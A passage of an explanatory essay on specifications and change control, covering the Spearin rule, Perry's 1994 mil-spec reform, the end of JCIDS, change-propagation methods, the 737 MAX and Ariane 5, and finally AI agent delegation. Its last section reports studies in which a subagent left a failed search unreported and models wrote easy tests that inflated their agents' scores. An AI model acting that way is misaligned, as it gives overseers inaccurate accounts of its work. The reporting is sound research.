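Brandeis added that Spearin might have borne the risk if the contract had not prescribed the sewer. Under the performance version in the table, he would probably have had to repair it at his own expense. He would also have had a reason to inspect the neighboring drains and to question the officials, who knew the sewers sometimes overflowed but never told him. He would presumably have charged more. Courts still apply the rule. Syfert's *United States v. Spearin*, an entry in an index of case law, lists a 2025 decision in which the federal appeals court for government contracts quoted it.

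A performance specification makes the supplier responsible for whether the design delivers the stated performance, but the buyer is still responsible for whether that performance is enough. If the Navy had asked for a sewer that could handle a 20-year storm and a 50-year storm had arrived, the Navy would have paid, as the Air Force did for the KC-46's boom.

### Perry's order

In October 1994, GAO reported that the Pentagon had been trying for over 20 years to rely less on military specifications, with only modest success. The Defense Science Board's *Final Report of Task Force on Specifications and Standards* (1977) had concluded that the documents themselves were less of a problem than the tendency to apply too many of them and enforce them too strictly. A program manager is unlikely to get into trouble for citing an unnecessary standard, but certainly will for leaving one out if an accident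 follows.

On June 29, 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry accepted the main recommendation of a team he had assigned to the problem. His memorandum, *Specifications & Standards* (Department of Defense, 1994), gave access to commercial technology as the first reason. Perry also wanted companies to develop and make military and civilian products together, which he expected to lower costs and widen the choice of suppliers.

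Programs buying new systems or major upgrades now had to use performance specifications. If that wasn't practicable, they had to use a nongovernment standard, such as one from an engineering society. They could use a military specification only as a last resort, with a waiver from the official who approved the program's milestones. Perry let the director of naval nuclear propulsion keep choosing the standards for the Navy's reactors, and he didn't require a waiver to buy more of an item already in the inventory.

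Another of Perry's rules limited which cited documents a contractor had to follow. A specification cites other documents, which cite others in turn. If a pump's specification cites ten standards, and each standard at every level cites ten more, the contractor must follow 1,110 documents after three levels. Under the rule, only the specification and the ten documents it cited directly were binding during production. The other 1,100 were guidance unless the contract itself named them.

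Perry also wanted the government to control only the functional and performance requirements, as far as practicable, and leave the detailed design to the contractor. This gave contractors control of a large part of the specification tree. A contractor could now change a bracket without government approval if the performance stayed the same.

The memorandum had a weakness that got less attention than the waivers. Perry told the services to reduce direct oversight by using process controls and nongovernment standards in place of some government testing and inspection. But a buyer who stops specifying the method needs more testing, because inspecting the materials no longer gives any assurance that the finished product will work. Companies with many customers can often supply that assurance from experience, but a company that makes a radar for one air force has no other customers to learn from.

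Most of the Pentagon's money was in existing contracts, so Perry later extended the change to them. In a memorandum, he explained that a single factory might be running several management and manufacturing systems for the same purpose because its contracts required different ones.

The Pentagon screened more than 30,000 documents. Under the reform, it canceled more than 9,600 without replacement and replaced another 3,500 with nongovernment standards, performance specifications, commercial descriptions or handbooks, according to the Defense Standardization Program, the office that manages the documents. Together these make up roughly 40 percent of those screened. In August 2026 the office's database still indexed more than 25,000 technical documents, according to Heaphy (2026), in *Defense Standardization Program Townhall*, and many of them are industry standards that the Pentagon has adopted.

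### What the reform saved

In February 1996, Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported that the Pentagon expected to save close to $1 billion a year from the reform. Procurement budgets were falling, and the Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that the Pentagon was counting on savings from acquisition reform to help pay for modernizing its forces.

There is less evidence that the savings appeared. The *Performance Requirements Study* (June 1999) found many anecdotes of purchases that had gone well, particularly large ones, but when it examined a sample of ordinary solicitations from one week in June 1998, it was too early to judge most of them. Commercial buying grew enormously. Federal News Network's *Buying commercial in DoD* reports that the department spent almost $75 billion under commercial procedures in fiscal 2011, nearly a fifth of its contract dollars.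 That figure shows how widely buyers used the procedures, but not what the same goods would have cost under the old rules. New laws had also pushed the department toward commercial products, so the memorandum was not the only cause of the growth.

The conversion itself cost money. *Reforming Mil-Specs*, a RAND study by Lorell, Drezner and Lowell (2001), examined the Navy's share of the work because it had gone over budget and missed the Navy's own deadline. The reform also caused problems for aircraft manufacturers, which had come to treat many military specifications for parts, materials and processes as if they were national standards. The Pentagon began canceling these specifications without asking the companies that depended on them.

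A detail specification is sometimes cheaper than a performance specification. In 2013, the Defense Standardization Program described a case involving vehicle armor. Many companies offered materials they thought were improvements, but purchasing staff couldn't judge whether one material could substitute for another, so imitations of the intended materials entered the supply chain and made vehicles perform worse. The military responded with strict detailed specifications, which the program expected to save about $50 million over 50,000 vehicles, or $1,000 each. The estimate comes from an office whose job is standards, but the reasoning holds up, because a performance specification for armor requires ballistic tests of samples from every supplier, which a description of a proven material makes unnecessary.

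### Reliability after the standards

The most serious criticism of the reform concerns reliability. In May 2008 a Defense Science Board task force on developmental testing reported a sharp rise in the number of systems that operational testers found unsuitable, mainly because they broke down too often or took too long to repair. The task force traced much of the problem to the 1990s.

The task force started from the fact that engineers can't add reliability at the end. They have to estimate early which parts will fail, run prototypes until something breaks, redesign the part, and run them again, a process called reliability growth. Military standards had directed contractors to plan and pay for this work, but those the Pentagon canceled included one of the main ones, MIL-STD-785. Without it, a contract might contain only a target, such as an average of 75 hours between failures, and a contractor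 short of money could put off the work needed to meet it. Over the same years the Pentagon cut the government engineers and testers who might have noticed the problem. The shortfall then came to light in operational testing, when the design was nearly finished and changes were expensive. The task force wanted contracts to require reliability growth again, and it wanted a standard that contracts could cite.

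Specifying a method can be worthwhile even when the buyer cares only about the result, because some results take so long to measure that the buyer learns them too late to act. An inspector can check a test plan for prototypes, for example, in the first year.

Specifying a method can also catch a mistake in the performance specification. The rescue drone's battery failed on the hillside because its specification left out the temperature. If an industry rule had required every outdoor battery to be tested at −20 °C, the supplier would have found the problem in its own laboratory. Many of the old military standards contained rules of this sort, drawn from earlier failures. The standards seldom recorded which failure had led to a rule, so a reviewer deciding what to cancel in the 1990s could not easily tell which rules prevented real failures and which were only habit.

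Still, the task force's case rests largely on timing, and other things changed at about the same time. The loss of staff alone might have done the damage, since a standard achieves little if nobody checks that contractors follow it. Weapons were also relying on far more software. Some reliability thresholds were doubtful from the start, possibly including the Gray Eagle's, and weapons had failed reliability tests before 1994. More standards also would not fix the many problems that programs already know about when they enter operational testing.

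Perry let naval nuclear propulsion keep its own standards, but the program also kept an unusually strong engineering staff and close control of its suppliers. Comparing it with other programs therefore can't establish which of these mattered.

The military's space programs gave up the most control over contractors and later reversed that policy. In the 1990s the Air Force gave some contractors "total system performance responsibility." Under this arrangement the company took charge of making the whole system work, and the government withdrew most of its oversight. One such program was SBIRS, a set of satellites that detect missile launches, and its costs later multiplied. After a run of launch failures in 1998 and 1999 and growing trouble with satellites, a panel led by Thomas Young, a former aerospace executive, examined the programs in 2003. Afterward, the Air Force's space acquisition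 center put a list of technical standards back into its contracts as binding requirements.

The Young panel blamed other problems more than the missing standards. It found that managers had put cost ahead of mission success, that budgets were unrealistic, that requirements kept changing, and that the government no longer had enough people able to manage the work. Restoring the standards addressed only part of this, and it is hard to say how much that contributed to any later improvement.

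In other fields, few canceled documents came back. In 2010 a senior Pentagon council began to review whether the department's requirements for reliability, quality, manufacturing and several other fields were adequate. In an article first published in 2011, Saunders (2016), who directed the standardization office, denied rumors that hundreds of canceled documents would return and said he expected fewer than a dozen. He conceded that some nongovernment standards resembled guidance more than requirements, because the philosophy of the 1990s had been to give contractors broad latitude, and that buyers could not easily put these standards in a contract.

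Saunders also pointed out that experts' time costs money whether they are writing a military standard or an industry one, which both sides tend to miss. A military standard looks free because the engineers who write it are already on the payroll, while an industry standard has a price on the cover.

### The end of the joint requirements process

Perry had also told officials to challenge requirements, because he thought the problem of one-of-a-kind military systems began before anyone chose a standard. In August 2025 the Pentagon turned to how requirements are set.

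Since 2003 the services had justified major new weapons through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. A service wrote documents that described a gap in its abilities and the requirements for a system to fill it. The documents then went through layers of review up to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' vice chiefs under the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Congressional officials estimated that this took about 800 days.

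A memorandum of August 20, 2025, began closing the system down. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a version dated November 7 that uses the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War, requires the council to stop approving the services' own requirements, as far as the law allows. Each service now approves its own, and the council ranks the forces' main operational problems once a year. Inside Government Contracts (2025), a law firm's blog, gives contested logistics, missile defense and drone swarms as examples.

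A new engineering office takes the top problems to companies and runs experiments with possible solutions. A new board then recommends funding for the solutions that work, from a reserve that starts with the fiscal 2027 budget. The few requirements that still need joint approval get a decision within 15 days, after a single round of comments.

"Supply troops on distant islands while an enemy attacks the ships" states a need without a solution, which is much closer to what NASA recommends than a document specifying a cargo drone's range. This approach goes further than Perry did, because a company may now propose a drone, a submarine or a better way of packing. But somebody still has to turn the chosen solution into specifications, and fewer people outside the service buying it will look at them.

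Most of the former officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* welcomed the change. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said the old process had produced "a lot of bureaucracy with very little added value" and that the council had liked every requirement the services brought to it. The record partly supports him, since the P-8A's key parameters never mentioned finding submarines despite years of joint review. Eric Felt, another former Air Force official, pointed out that the most successful recent programs had all been exempt from JCIDS. But programs that win exemptions may also have more urgent needs and more attention from senior leaders, which weakens this evidence.

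A senior service official, speaking anonymously, worried about losing the council's check, which was supposed to catch problems across services. For example, if the Army buys small drones for use in the Pacific, commanders there may find that the drones can't cover the distances. The official accepted that the Pentagon would move faster but asked whether it would be "faster in the right direction".

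### GAO's verdict on the plans

The services had to review their requirements processes and then write reform plans. GAO assessed the plans in *Weapon Systems Acquisition: Military Services' Requirements and Portfolio Management Reforms Risk Missing Goals*, published on December 3, 2026. According to the report, a new weapon takes 12 years on average to reach the troops. GAO agreed that the old policies had failed. Difficulty using feedback from users and sharing data had contributed to billions of dollars in spending on weapons that did not consistently meet troops' needs or arrive when needed.

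GAO compared each service's plan with the practices that leading companies use to manage a portfolio, a group of related products that one manager oversees. The plans provided for the people affected to give portfolio managers their views. They did not fully provide for iterative development, in which a company builds a basic version, learns from its users, and improves it. They also did not fully let portfolio managers make trade-offs, such as giving up some range to deliver a year sooner. GAO found that the services hesitated to hand over that much authority and had trouble joining requirements, budgets and purchasing, which had always run separately. It recommended changes while the policies were still being finished.

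GAO was judging plans, so it was predicting problems rather than documenting them. The comparison with companies is also limited, because a company learns quickly that a product is wrong when customers stop buying it, while a missile may go years without being fired. If anything, this difference makes the weakness in iterative development more serious for the military, because giving troops early versions is its best substitute for customer feedback.

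The Pentagon has struggled to follow through on reforms of this kind before. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that the Pentagon had not fully implemented its existing measures to speed up its work. Some programs had entered the rapid pathway with technology that needed longer to develop.

### Freedom for the supplier, work for the buyer

Under a design specification, the people who write the design do most of the thinking about whether a product will serve its users, and they do it before the contract. If they are right, the buyer needs only an inspector. Under a performance specification, the supplier may find a better or cheaper design, and the buyer needs tests good enough to tell whether it works. Under a ranked problem, the buyer doesn't know what will arrive, so it also needs troops who can try the candidates in realistic conditions and officials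 who will act on the troops' reports.

Each step gives suppliers more freedom and leaves more for validation to check. The Pentagon has twice taken such a step while reducing its means of validation. In 1994 Perry cut direct oversight in the same memorandum that made performance specifications the rule, and the testing workforce shrank in the following years. In 2025 Hegseth ordered the cut to DOT&E less than three months before the end of JCIDS. The new engineering office's experiments could fill some of the gap, but the office must also find solutions quickly, and it is poorly placed to report that a weapon it picked doesn't work.

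## When needs change partway through

The need for a weapon can change during the years it takes to build, whether its specification describes a result or a method. The rescue drone has the same problem on a smaller scale once the rescue service takes over the pine-covered valley, where the drone's camera is little use.

### One change, from request to retest

Change control is the procedure for altering a baseline. It starts with a change request, a short document stating which requirement should change and why. The rescuers point out that most lost walkers carry a phone, and that a small radio receiver can pick up a phone's signal through trees. The program office therefore proposes a new requirement: "The drone system shall locate a switched-on mobile phone under tree cover to within 50 meters."

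The next step is impact analysis, in which engineers work out what else would have to change. The receiver weighs 400 grams, and carrying it raises the drone's power draw from 540 watts to 585. The engineers follow the trace links from the search requirement to the power specification and on to the battery specification. A 40-minute search would now use 390 watt-hours and the flight out and back 65, for a total of 455, which is more than the 420 the battery holds.

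The owner of each affected part then estimates the cost and delay. Suppose the receiver costs $90,000, a larger battery $40,000, frame changes $20,000, and repeated tests $30,000, for a total of $180,000.

A change control board, with members from the program office, the manufacturer and ideally the users, can approve the request, reject it or put it off until a later version. It can also look for a cheaper way to meet the need. If the drone keeps its old battery, it has 355 watt-hours for the search after allowing for the flight out and back, enough to search for 36 minutes and cover 1.8 square kilometers instead of 2. Only the rescuers can judge whether that loss matters, which is a good reason to give one of them a seat on the board.

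After approval, the program office issues a new baseline and amends the manufacturer's contract, and the manufacturer updates the lower-level specifications and their trace links. Engineers then repeat the tests whose results may no longer be valid. The heavier drone needs another timed flight and another in the cold, and engineers should check whether the new receiver disturbs the compass. They don't need to repeat the glove test on the tablet unless the receiver adds a button. A wrongly skipped test is hard to notice because the matrix still lists its old result as a pass.

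Kilpinen, in a doctoral thesis written with aerospace and telecommunications companies, concluded that the quality and timing of impact analysis can significantly affect how fast a design project moves. An analysis that arrives after the board has voted is too late to help it avoid an overrun.

### Two ways to compute impact

The simplest calculation is reachability, in which software starts at the changed item, follows every trace link, and marks everything it reaches. This usually marks too much. If every item links to three others and no two paths meet, four steps reach 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 items, more than the drone's hundred or so system requirements. The 12-kilogram mass limit alone links to every part, so any change that adds weight marks the whole drone.

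Reachability can also miss real effects, because it follows only recorded links. If nobody recorded that the battery's magnetic field can turn the compass, a change to the battery won't mark the compass. Links recovered by a language model would add false alarms. A path from a requirement to a code file and on to another requirement uses two links. Only 18 percent of the links recovered by the single agent that Banerjee and colleagues tested were correct. At that rate, if the errors are independent, both links would be correct about 3 percent of the time.

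Clarkson, Simons and Eckert (2004) developed the change prediction method to rank the effects instead of just marking them. Engineers first estimate two numbers for each pair of parts. The likelihood *l* is the chance that a change in one part forces a change in the other. The impact *i* is the share of the second part's design work that they would have to redo. For a change that starts in part *a*, the combined likelihood L and the combined risk R for part *b* are:

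L = 1 − ∏ (1 − σᵤ × lᵤ)

R = 1 − ∏ (1 − σᵤ × lᵤ × iᵤ)

Here *u* stands for each part that can pass the change directly to *b*, and σᵤ is the chance that the change reaches *u*. If the change starts at *u*, σᵤ is 1. The symbol ∏ means multiplying the brackets for all such parts. Each bracket is the chance that the change does not reach *b* directly from that part, so L is the chance that it arrives from at least one of them.

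Suppose the drone's engineers make these estimates for the new receiver:

| Change passes from | To | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Battery | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Receiver | Frame | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Battery | Frame | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Frame | Battery | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The receiver needs only a new bracket on the frame, which is a small job, but a larger battery needs a larger bay, which is a big job. The frame's combined likelihood is 1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.5 × 0.6), or 0.51. Its combined risk is 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.2)(1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 0.23. The same steps give the battery's figures.

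| Part | Direct risk | Combined likelihood | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Frame | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When indirect effects are included, the frame carries slightly more risk than the battery. An engineer who looked only at direct effects would worry about the battery and ignore the frame.

The calculation is only as accurate as the engineers' estimates, which are guesses. It also treats the routes as independent, although one heavy receiver might cause trouble along both. Setting it up takes work, since a system with 46 parts has 2,070 ordered pairs and could need 4,140 estimates.

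The method does help to show where spare capacity would be useful. *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products*, based on case studies at an aerospace company and an automotive company, found that changes tend to spread when connected parts have too little margin between them, when a change encroaches on a design constraint, or when the company's tools and processes for handling changes fall short. The drone's battery specification had no margin. If it had called for 460 watt-hours, the receiver would not have forced a new battery, and the frame's risk would have dropped from 0.23 to 0.06.

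*Change propagation analysis for systems with design margins* adds margins to the method and tests it on a hairdryer. The best place for extra margin depended on the margin already there, its cost, and the part's position in the network. It was not necessarily the most central part or the most likely source of changes.

### Eight years of change requests

*Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems* (Giffin et al., 2009) examines about 41,500 change requests from the design of a complex sensor system, covering eight years and 46 areas of the system. At 250 working days a year, that is about 20 requests a day, too many for a single board to discuss them all at length.

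The program carried out only 48.2 percent of the proposed changes, or about 20,000. The rejected requests still took work, because someone had to analyze each one before turning it down.

The records linked many requests as parents, children or siblings, so Giffin and colleagues could follow how one change led to others. The largest connected group contained more than 2,500 requests. They scored each area with a change propagation index:

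CPI = (changes passed on − changes received) / (changes passed on + changes received)

An area that receives 20 changes from its neighbors and passes on 60 scores +0.5 and is called a multiplier, while one that receives 60 and passes on 20 scores −0.5 and is called an absorber. Multipliers deserve the most attention from a board, because approving one change there commits the program to several more elsewhere. A board that estimates the cost of each request separately will underestimate the cost of changing a multiplier.

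Change activity peaked late in the program, when integration and functional testing exposed work that engineers had to redo. Many of the change requests therefore came from engineers finding that the design didn't work, rather than from users changing what they wanted.

These records come from one program and include only the connections that somebody wrote down. If an engineer filed a knock-on change as a new request without naming the change that caused it, it looks like a separate change, so changes probably spread further than the records show.

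### The cost of changed requirements

GAO's *Assessments of Selected Weapon Programs* (2008) reported that 63 percent of the 46 programs surveyed had changed their requirements since system development began. Development costs in those programs had grown by an average of 72 percent over the first estimates, compared with 11 percent in programs whose requirements had not changed.

The 72 percent average leaves out the C-130J transport plane, which would raise it to 210 percent. If the average covers about 29 programs, the C-130J's development costs must have grown by roughly 4,000 percent. GAO was right to exclude that program and to disclose it, but an average that one program can nearly triple is a weak basis for a general rule.

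It is harder to tell what caused the growth. GAO counted reductions and deferments as changes, along with additions, so a program that overran its budget and then dropped a requirement to save money counts as having changed requirements, even though the overrun came first. A late program also has more time for its needs to change. Difficult programs may both overrun and revise their requirements for the same reason, such as a technology that doesn't work yet. In the same assessment, programs that started with immature technologies had 44 percent more growth in development cost than those that started with mature ones. GAO later linked better outcomes to modest requirements and detailed early engineering, which would presumably also give programs less reason to change their requirements.

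*Sources of weapon system cost growth* (Bolten, 2008), a RAND study, divides the cost growth of 35 programs by cause. On average, requirements growth added 13 percent to total cost, changes in the quantity bought added 22 percent, errors in cost estimation 10 percent and schedule changes 9 percent. These figures cover production as well as development, so they aren't directly comparable with GAO's. But 13 percent is far less than the 61-point gap between GAO's two groups, which suggests that much of that gap has other causes.

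Even the 13 percent is uncertain. If a new requirement makes a weapon more expensive, the Pentagon may buy fewer, which lowers the total bill and hides part of the cost of the change. Slides published by NDIA (2014), a defense industry association, covered root-cause studies of six troubled programs. All six had changed their purchase quantities, but the change was typically a symptom of some other problem.

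A new requirement may also be worth its price. The Institute for Defense Analyses warned that the cost of improving a system can look like growth in the cost of the original one. If the rescue service pays $180,000 for a phone receiver that finds people under trees, the drone goes over budget, but the service also gets a capability it didn't originally order.

Resetting a baseline can also obscure a program's history. In GAO's 2008 data, 58 percent of 43 programs had reset their baseline at least once, and the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft program had done so 10 times. According to the Defense Business Board's *Addressing the Root Causes of Acquisition Cost Growth* (2008), managers lose sight of the nature of the cost growth once a program resets its baseline. Recording the reason for each approved change and its cost would at least help later readers tell whether growth came from new needs or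 earlier mistakes.

### More authority for a flight-control function

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after takeoff, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a function in the flight-control computer, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

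The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how a flight control function changed during development. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed. During flight testing, the company extended it to low speeds because the aircraft's behavior near a stall was unacceptable without it.

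The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it at one time from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The original version also acted only under a high load on the wings, as in a steep turn. A slow approach to a stall has no such load, so Boeing dropped that condition. A false reading from a single sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was then enough to set MCAS off. MCAS could also start again after the pilots corrected the stabilizer. The FAA listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

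Boeing's analysis assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move a little over 1 degree in that time, which the pilot should be able to overcome. With the original limit of 0.6 degrees, MCAS would have stopped after about two seconds, however slow the pilot was. With the new limit it could run for nine seconds, so the safety of the new design depended on an assumption about pilots that had been a minor detail in the original.

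The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind this assumption. In studies of private pilots, some took many seconds or even minutes to recognize a malfunction and respond. An airline crew also has to identify the failure amid several alarms, without the advance knowledge that test pilots have.

Boeing didn't consistently update its safety analyses as MCAS grew. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment never described the extension to low speed, and nobody evaluated its possible effects in the cockpit. The safety assessment also multiplied the chance of an MCAS failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance of the aircraft being in a certain part of its range of speeds and maneuvers. MCAS could therefore fail as often as one time in 10,000 and still meet a target of one in 10 million. That multiplier is hard to defend when a false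 sensor reading can trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

The people who needed to know about the change learned little about it. Boeing had revised the previous 737's documents instead of writing new ones, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. Important assumptions appeared only in internal Boeing papers. Boeing and the FAA left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the FAA group that assessed pilot training wasn't fully aware of it. The FAA at first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) summarized the review's findings as a failure to brief regulators adequately, but the review also faulted the FAA's staffing and outdated guidance.

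Under the US rule for modified aircraft, a form of impact analysis, a manufacturer has to reassess only the areas it changes and the areas those changes affect. The review team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but not for their combined effect. The team thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would likely have demanded further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the pilots' other pitch control.

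The certification process was one of several causes. In the Indonesian accident, investigators also found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor and that the airline's records of earlier trouble with the aircraft were incomplete.

### The same software on a different flight path

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved and broke up about 40 seconds after its engines started. Its guidance unit ran software that had worked well on the smaller Ariane 4.

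An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions found that one calculation in the software was useful only before liftoff but kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. It did so because on an earlier version of Ariane this made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown. The calculation produced a number that grew with the rocket's horizontal speed, and the software stored it in a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The number never came close to that limit so early in an Ariane 4 flight, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast and exceeded it.

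The guidance unit treated the overflow as a hardware fault and shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

The programmers had considered this kind of overflow. They protected four of the seven vulnerable numbers and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they reasoned that those three could not grow too large. This was a sound environment assumption for Ariane 4. But the companies had agreed not to include Ariane 5's flight path in the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. A simulation using the new flight path would have exposed the fault before launch.

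On the 737 MAX, the specification changed while an old assumption about pilots stayed in place. The Ariane 5 guidance software stayed the same while its operating conditions changed, so an impact analysis that starts from modified code would never have marked it. To catch the problem, engineers would have needed trace links from the flight path to the assumption about horizontal speed, and from there to the three unprotected variables.

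The rescue drone could fail in the same way. Its automatic return relies on a clear path home, and the ridges in the new valley may be higher. The rescuers' request for a phone receiver doesn't involve this function, so an analysis of that request wouldn't examine it. The board should therefore check which assumptions the new valley breaks, as well as analyze the request.

### Freezing requirements or letting them move

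A program can avoid most of these difficulties by refusing changes. GAO's 2010 *Defense Acquisitions* reported that programs with stable costs and schedules resisted new requirements after approval. Freezing requirements saves suppliers from redoing finished work and keeps old test results valid. It also discourages officials from adding features just because someone senior asked for them. But the stable programs in the report also had mature technologies, realistic estimates and affordable requirements, so refusing changes may have been easy for them.

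Users' needs keep changing after a program freezes its requirements documents. If each requirement had a 5 percent chance of going out of date in any year, 10 percent would be out of date after two years and 46 percent after 12. A program that holds to its baseline for 12 years can therefore deliver exactly what it promised, with excellent cost figures, and still fail its users.

The Army bought thousands of augmented-reality headsets before it knew whether they would work for soldiers. After three acquisition efforts in eight years, the program had produced nearly 10,000 units of its first two versions. GAO reported in 2026 that these units don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, though some may be used for testing. GAO blames this kind of waste on programs that "fail slow" by spending for years on a fixed plan while technology advances elsewhere. Changing the headset's requirements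 partway through might not have helped, since the first versions might have been poor under any specification.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) welcomed a December 2008 Pentagon policy under which configuration steering boards would review requirements changes on major programs and could remove requirements to save money, a step called descoping. A GAO review in 2011 found that programs in development used the boards mostly to consider changes and descoping, while programs in production used them to prevent changes. But managers hesitated to propose cuts because they were used to giving troops what they asked for, preferred not to send decisions up to senior officials, and feared that Congress or the Pentagon would take any savings out of their budgets. A board that receives many requests to add requirements and few to remove them will tend to make a system larger, even if it judges each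 request well. The 2025 reform, which lets each service approve its own requirements, will speed up these decisions but does not remove managers' incentives to avoid proposing cuts.

Buyers can handle changing needs by developing a system in shorter versions. They freeze a small set of requirements for two or three years, field the result, and put new needs into the next version. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* favored incremental strategies of this kind and advised splitting large, complex programs into smaller ones where possible. It also found that programs with extreme cost growth were much larger and more complex than those with little growth, so the smaller programs may have done well because their jobs were easier. Some things, such as a submarine hull, can't be fielded in parts, and every version needs its own tests.

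The board could deliver the first version of the drone to the original valley on time and add the phone receiver in the second. This works best if the first version already has a spare connector, 400 grams of unused mass allowance and a battery with 40 extra watt-hours. These would cost little now and would let the second version keep the same frame and battery. But if the rescuers choose a different device next year, this spare capacity may not suit it. Until the second version arrives, walkers will still go missing under the pines, so the service needs to tell its volunteers plainly that the drone can't search there.

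## Splitting a task among AI agents

Program offices and suppliers can take years to split a need into specifications, while AI agents do something similar in seconds. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, for example by searching the web or running code. A lead agent, or orchestrator, can divide a large request among other agents, called subagents, and merge their results.

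### Briefs and reports

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and its accuracy tends to fall as the context fills up. Delegating keeps the lead agent's context short. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the lead agent writes a brief, and a subagent reads the web pages and returns only a condensed report. The brief is the subagent's only information about the investigation, and the lead agent can't watch it work. When a brief contains only a simple instruction, subagents tend to search aimlessly or look up facts that the lead agent has already confirmed, so *SearchSwarm* calls for fuller briefs.

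*SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well models manage teams of agents. It scores a lead agent higher for assigning concrete, bounded subtasks and lower for assigning vague roles such as "help me think" or giving subagents overlapping jobs. When merging results, a good lead agent waits for the most relevant ones and settles disagreements by examining each subagent's evidence.

When a lead agent splits a task among subagents, several systems engineering steps are usually missing. *DecisionBench* (2026) gives its lead agent basic instructions to plan before acting, keep track of open subgoals, cite the tool result behind each factual claim, and avoid needless tool calls. The instructions don't require the agent to list the request's clauses, link each subtask to a clause, give a reason for each subtask, or compare the finished answer with the request. There is also no baseline, so if the lead agent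 revises its plan halfway through, some subagents may still be working from the old one.

### Bad briefs, lost context and weak checks

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 records of work by agent teams built with seven popular frameworks. It identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples, with their shares |
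|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Agent ignores an explicit instruction (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Agent drifts from its task (7.4%) or goes ahead without asking about something unclear (6.8%) |
| Checking | 23.5% | Agent approves a wrong result (9.1%), checks too little (8.2%) or stops too early (6.2%) |

The 44.2 percent figure overstates how much better briefs would help, because it includes cases where an agent ignored a clear instruction.

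A later experiment shows how briefs go wrong. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models requests for several unrelated facts, such as the publication years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In others, a lead agent was either allowed or required to pass the questions to subagents that ran the same model and had the same search tool. Some facts were old enough to be in the models' training data, and others were too recent. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

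| Setup | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| One agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Lead agent may delegate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Lead agent must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation hurt most when the lead agent didn't already have the answer. GPT-5's score on economic growth rates for 2025 fell from 0.89 when it worked alone to 0.35 when it had to delegate. Lead agents often added details to their briefs, and for recent facts many of these were wrong. One lead agent was asked about a new book, *The Calamity Club*, and told its subagent to find the release year of a film with that title. Like the 10 °C figure in the drone's camera specification, the added detail was a guess that the subagent had to treat as a requirement.

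Information also got lost on the way back to the lead agent. One subagent couldn't open the World Bank's website, which blocks automated visitors, and didn't report this, so the lead agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. In another run, a subagent correctly reported that a novel came out in 2016, but the lead agent rejected this because it remembered the year as 2022. Telling subagents to report failed searches helped only a little.

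One agent can easily look up five facts, so the experiment shows little about how delegation works on jobs too long for one context window. All four models also date from 2025, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites newer comparisons in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a longer job, building a working AI agent for a business. A simulated customer gave a broad description and revealed the details only when asked. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models, drew out only 65 percent of the requirements. In the researchers' own setup, a lead agent wrote instructions for a coding subagent that saw nothing else. In 29 of 292 builds, the exact names of the input and output fields were lost in this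 hand-off, though the strongest models didn't have this problem.

The models also wrote their own tests, which were too easy. In 86 of 132 builds, the new agent scored nearly perfectly on them but much worse on the researchers' hidden tests. Half of the models' test sets had no more than about seven cases. When Claude Opus 4.8 used its tests to improve its agents, their scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on those tests and 3.2 points on the hidden ones.

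Weak checks were also associated with failure in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), where agents running on Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved a result in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. Part of this gap is inevitable, because any agent that checks a wrong answer and still submits it has wrongly approved a result.

### Writing the check first

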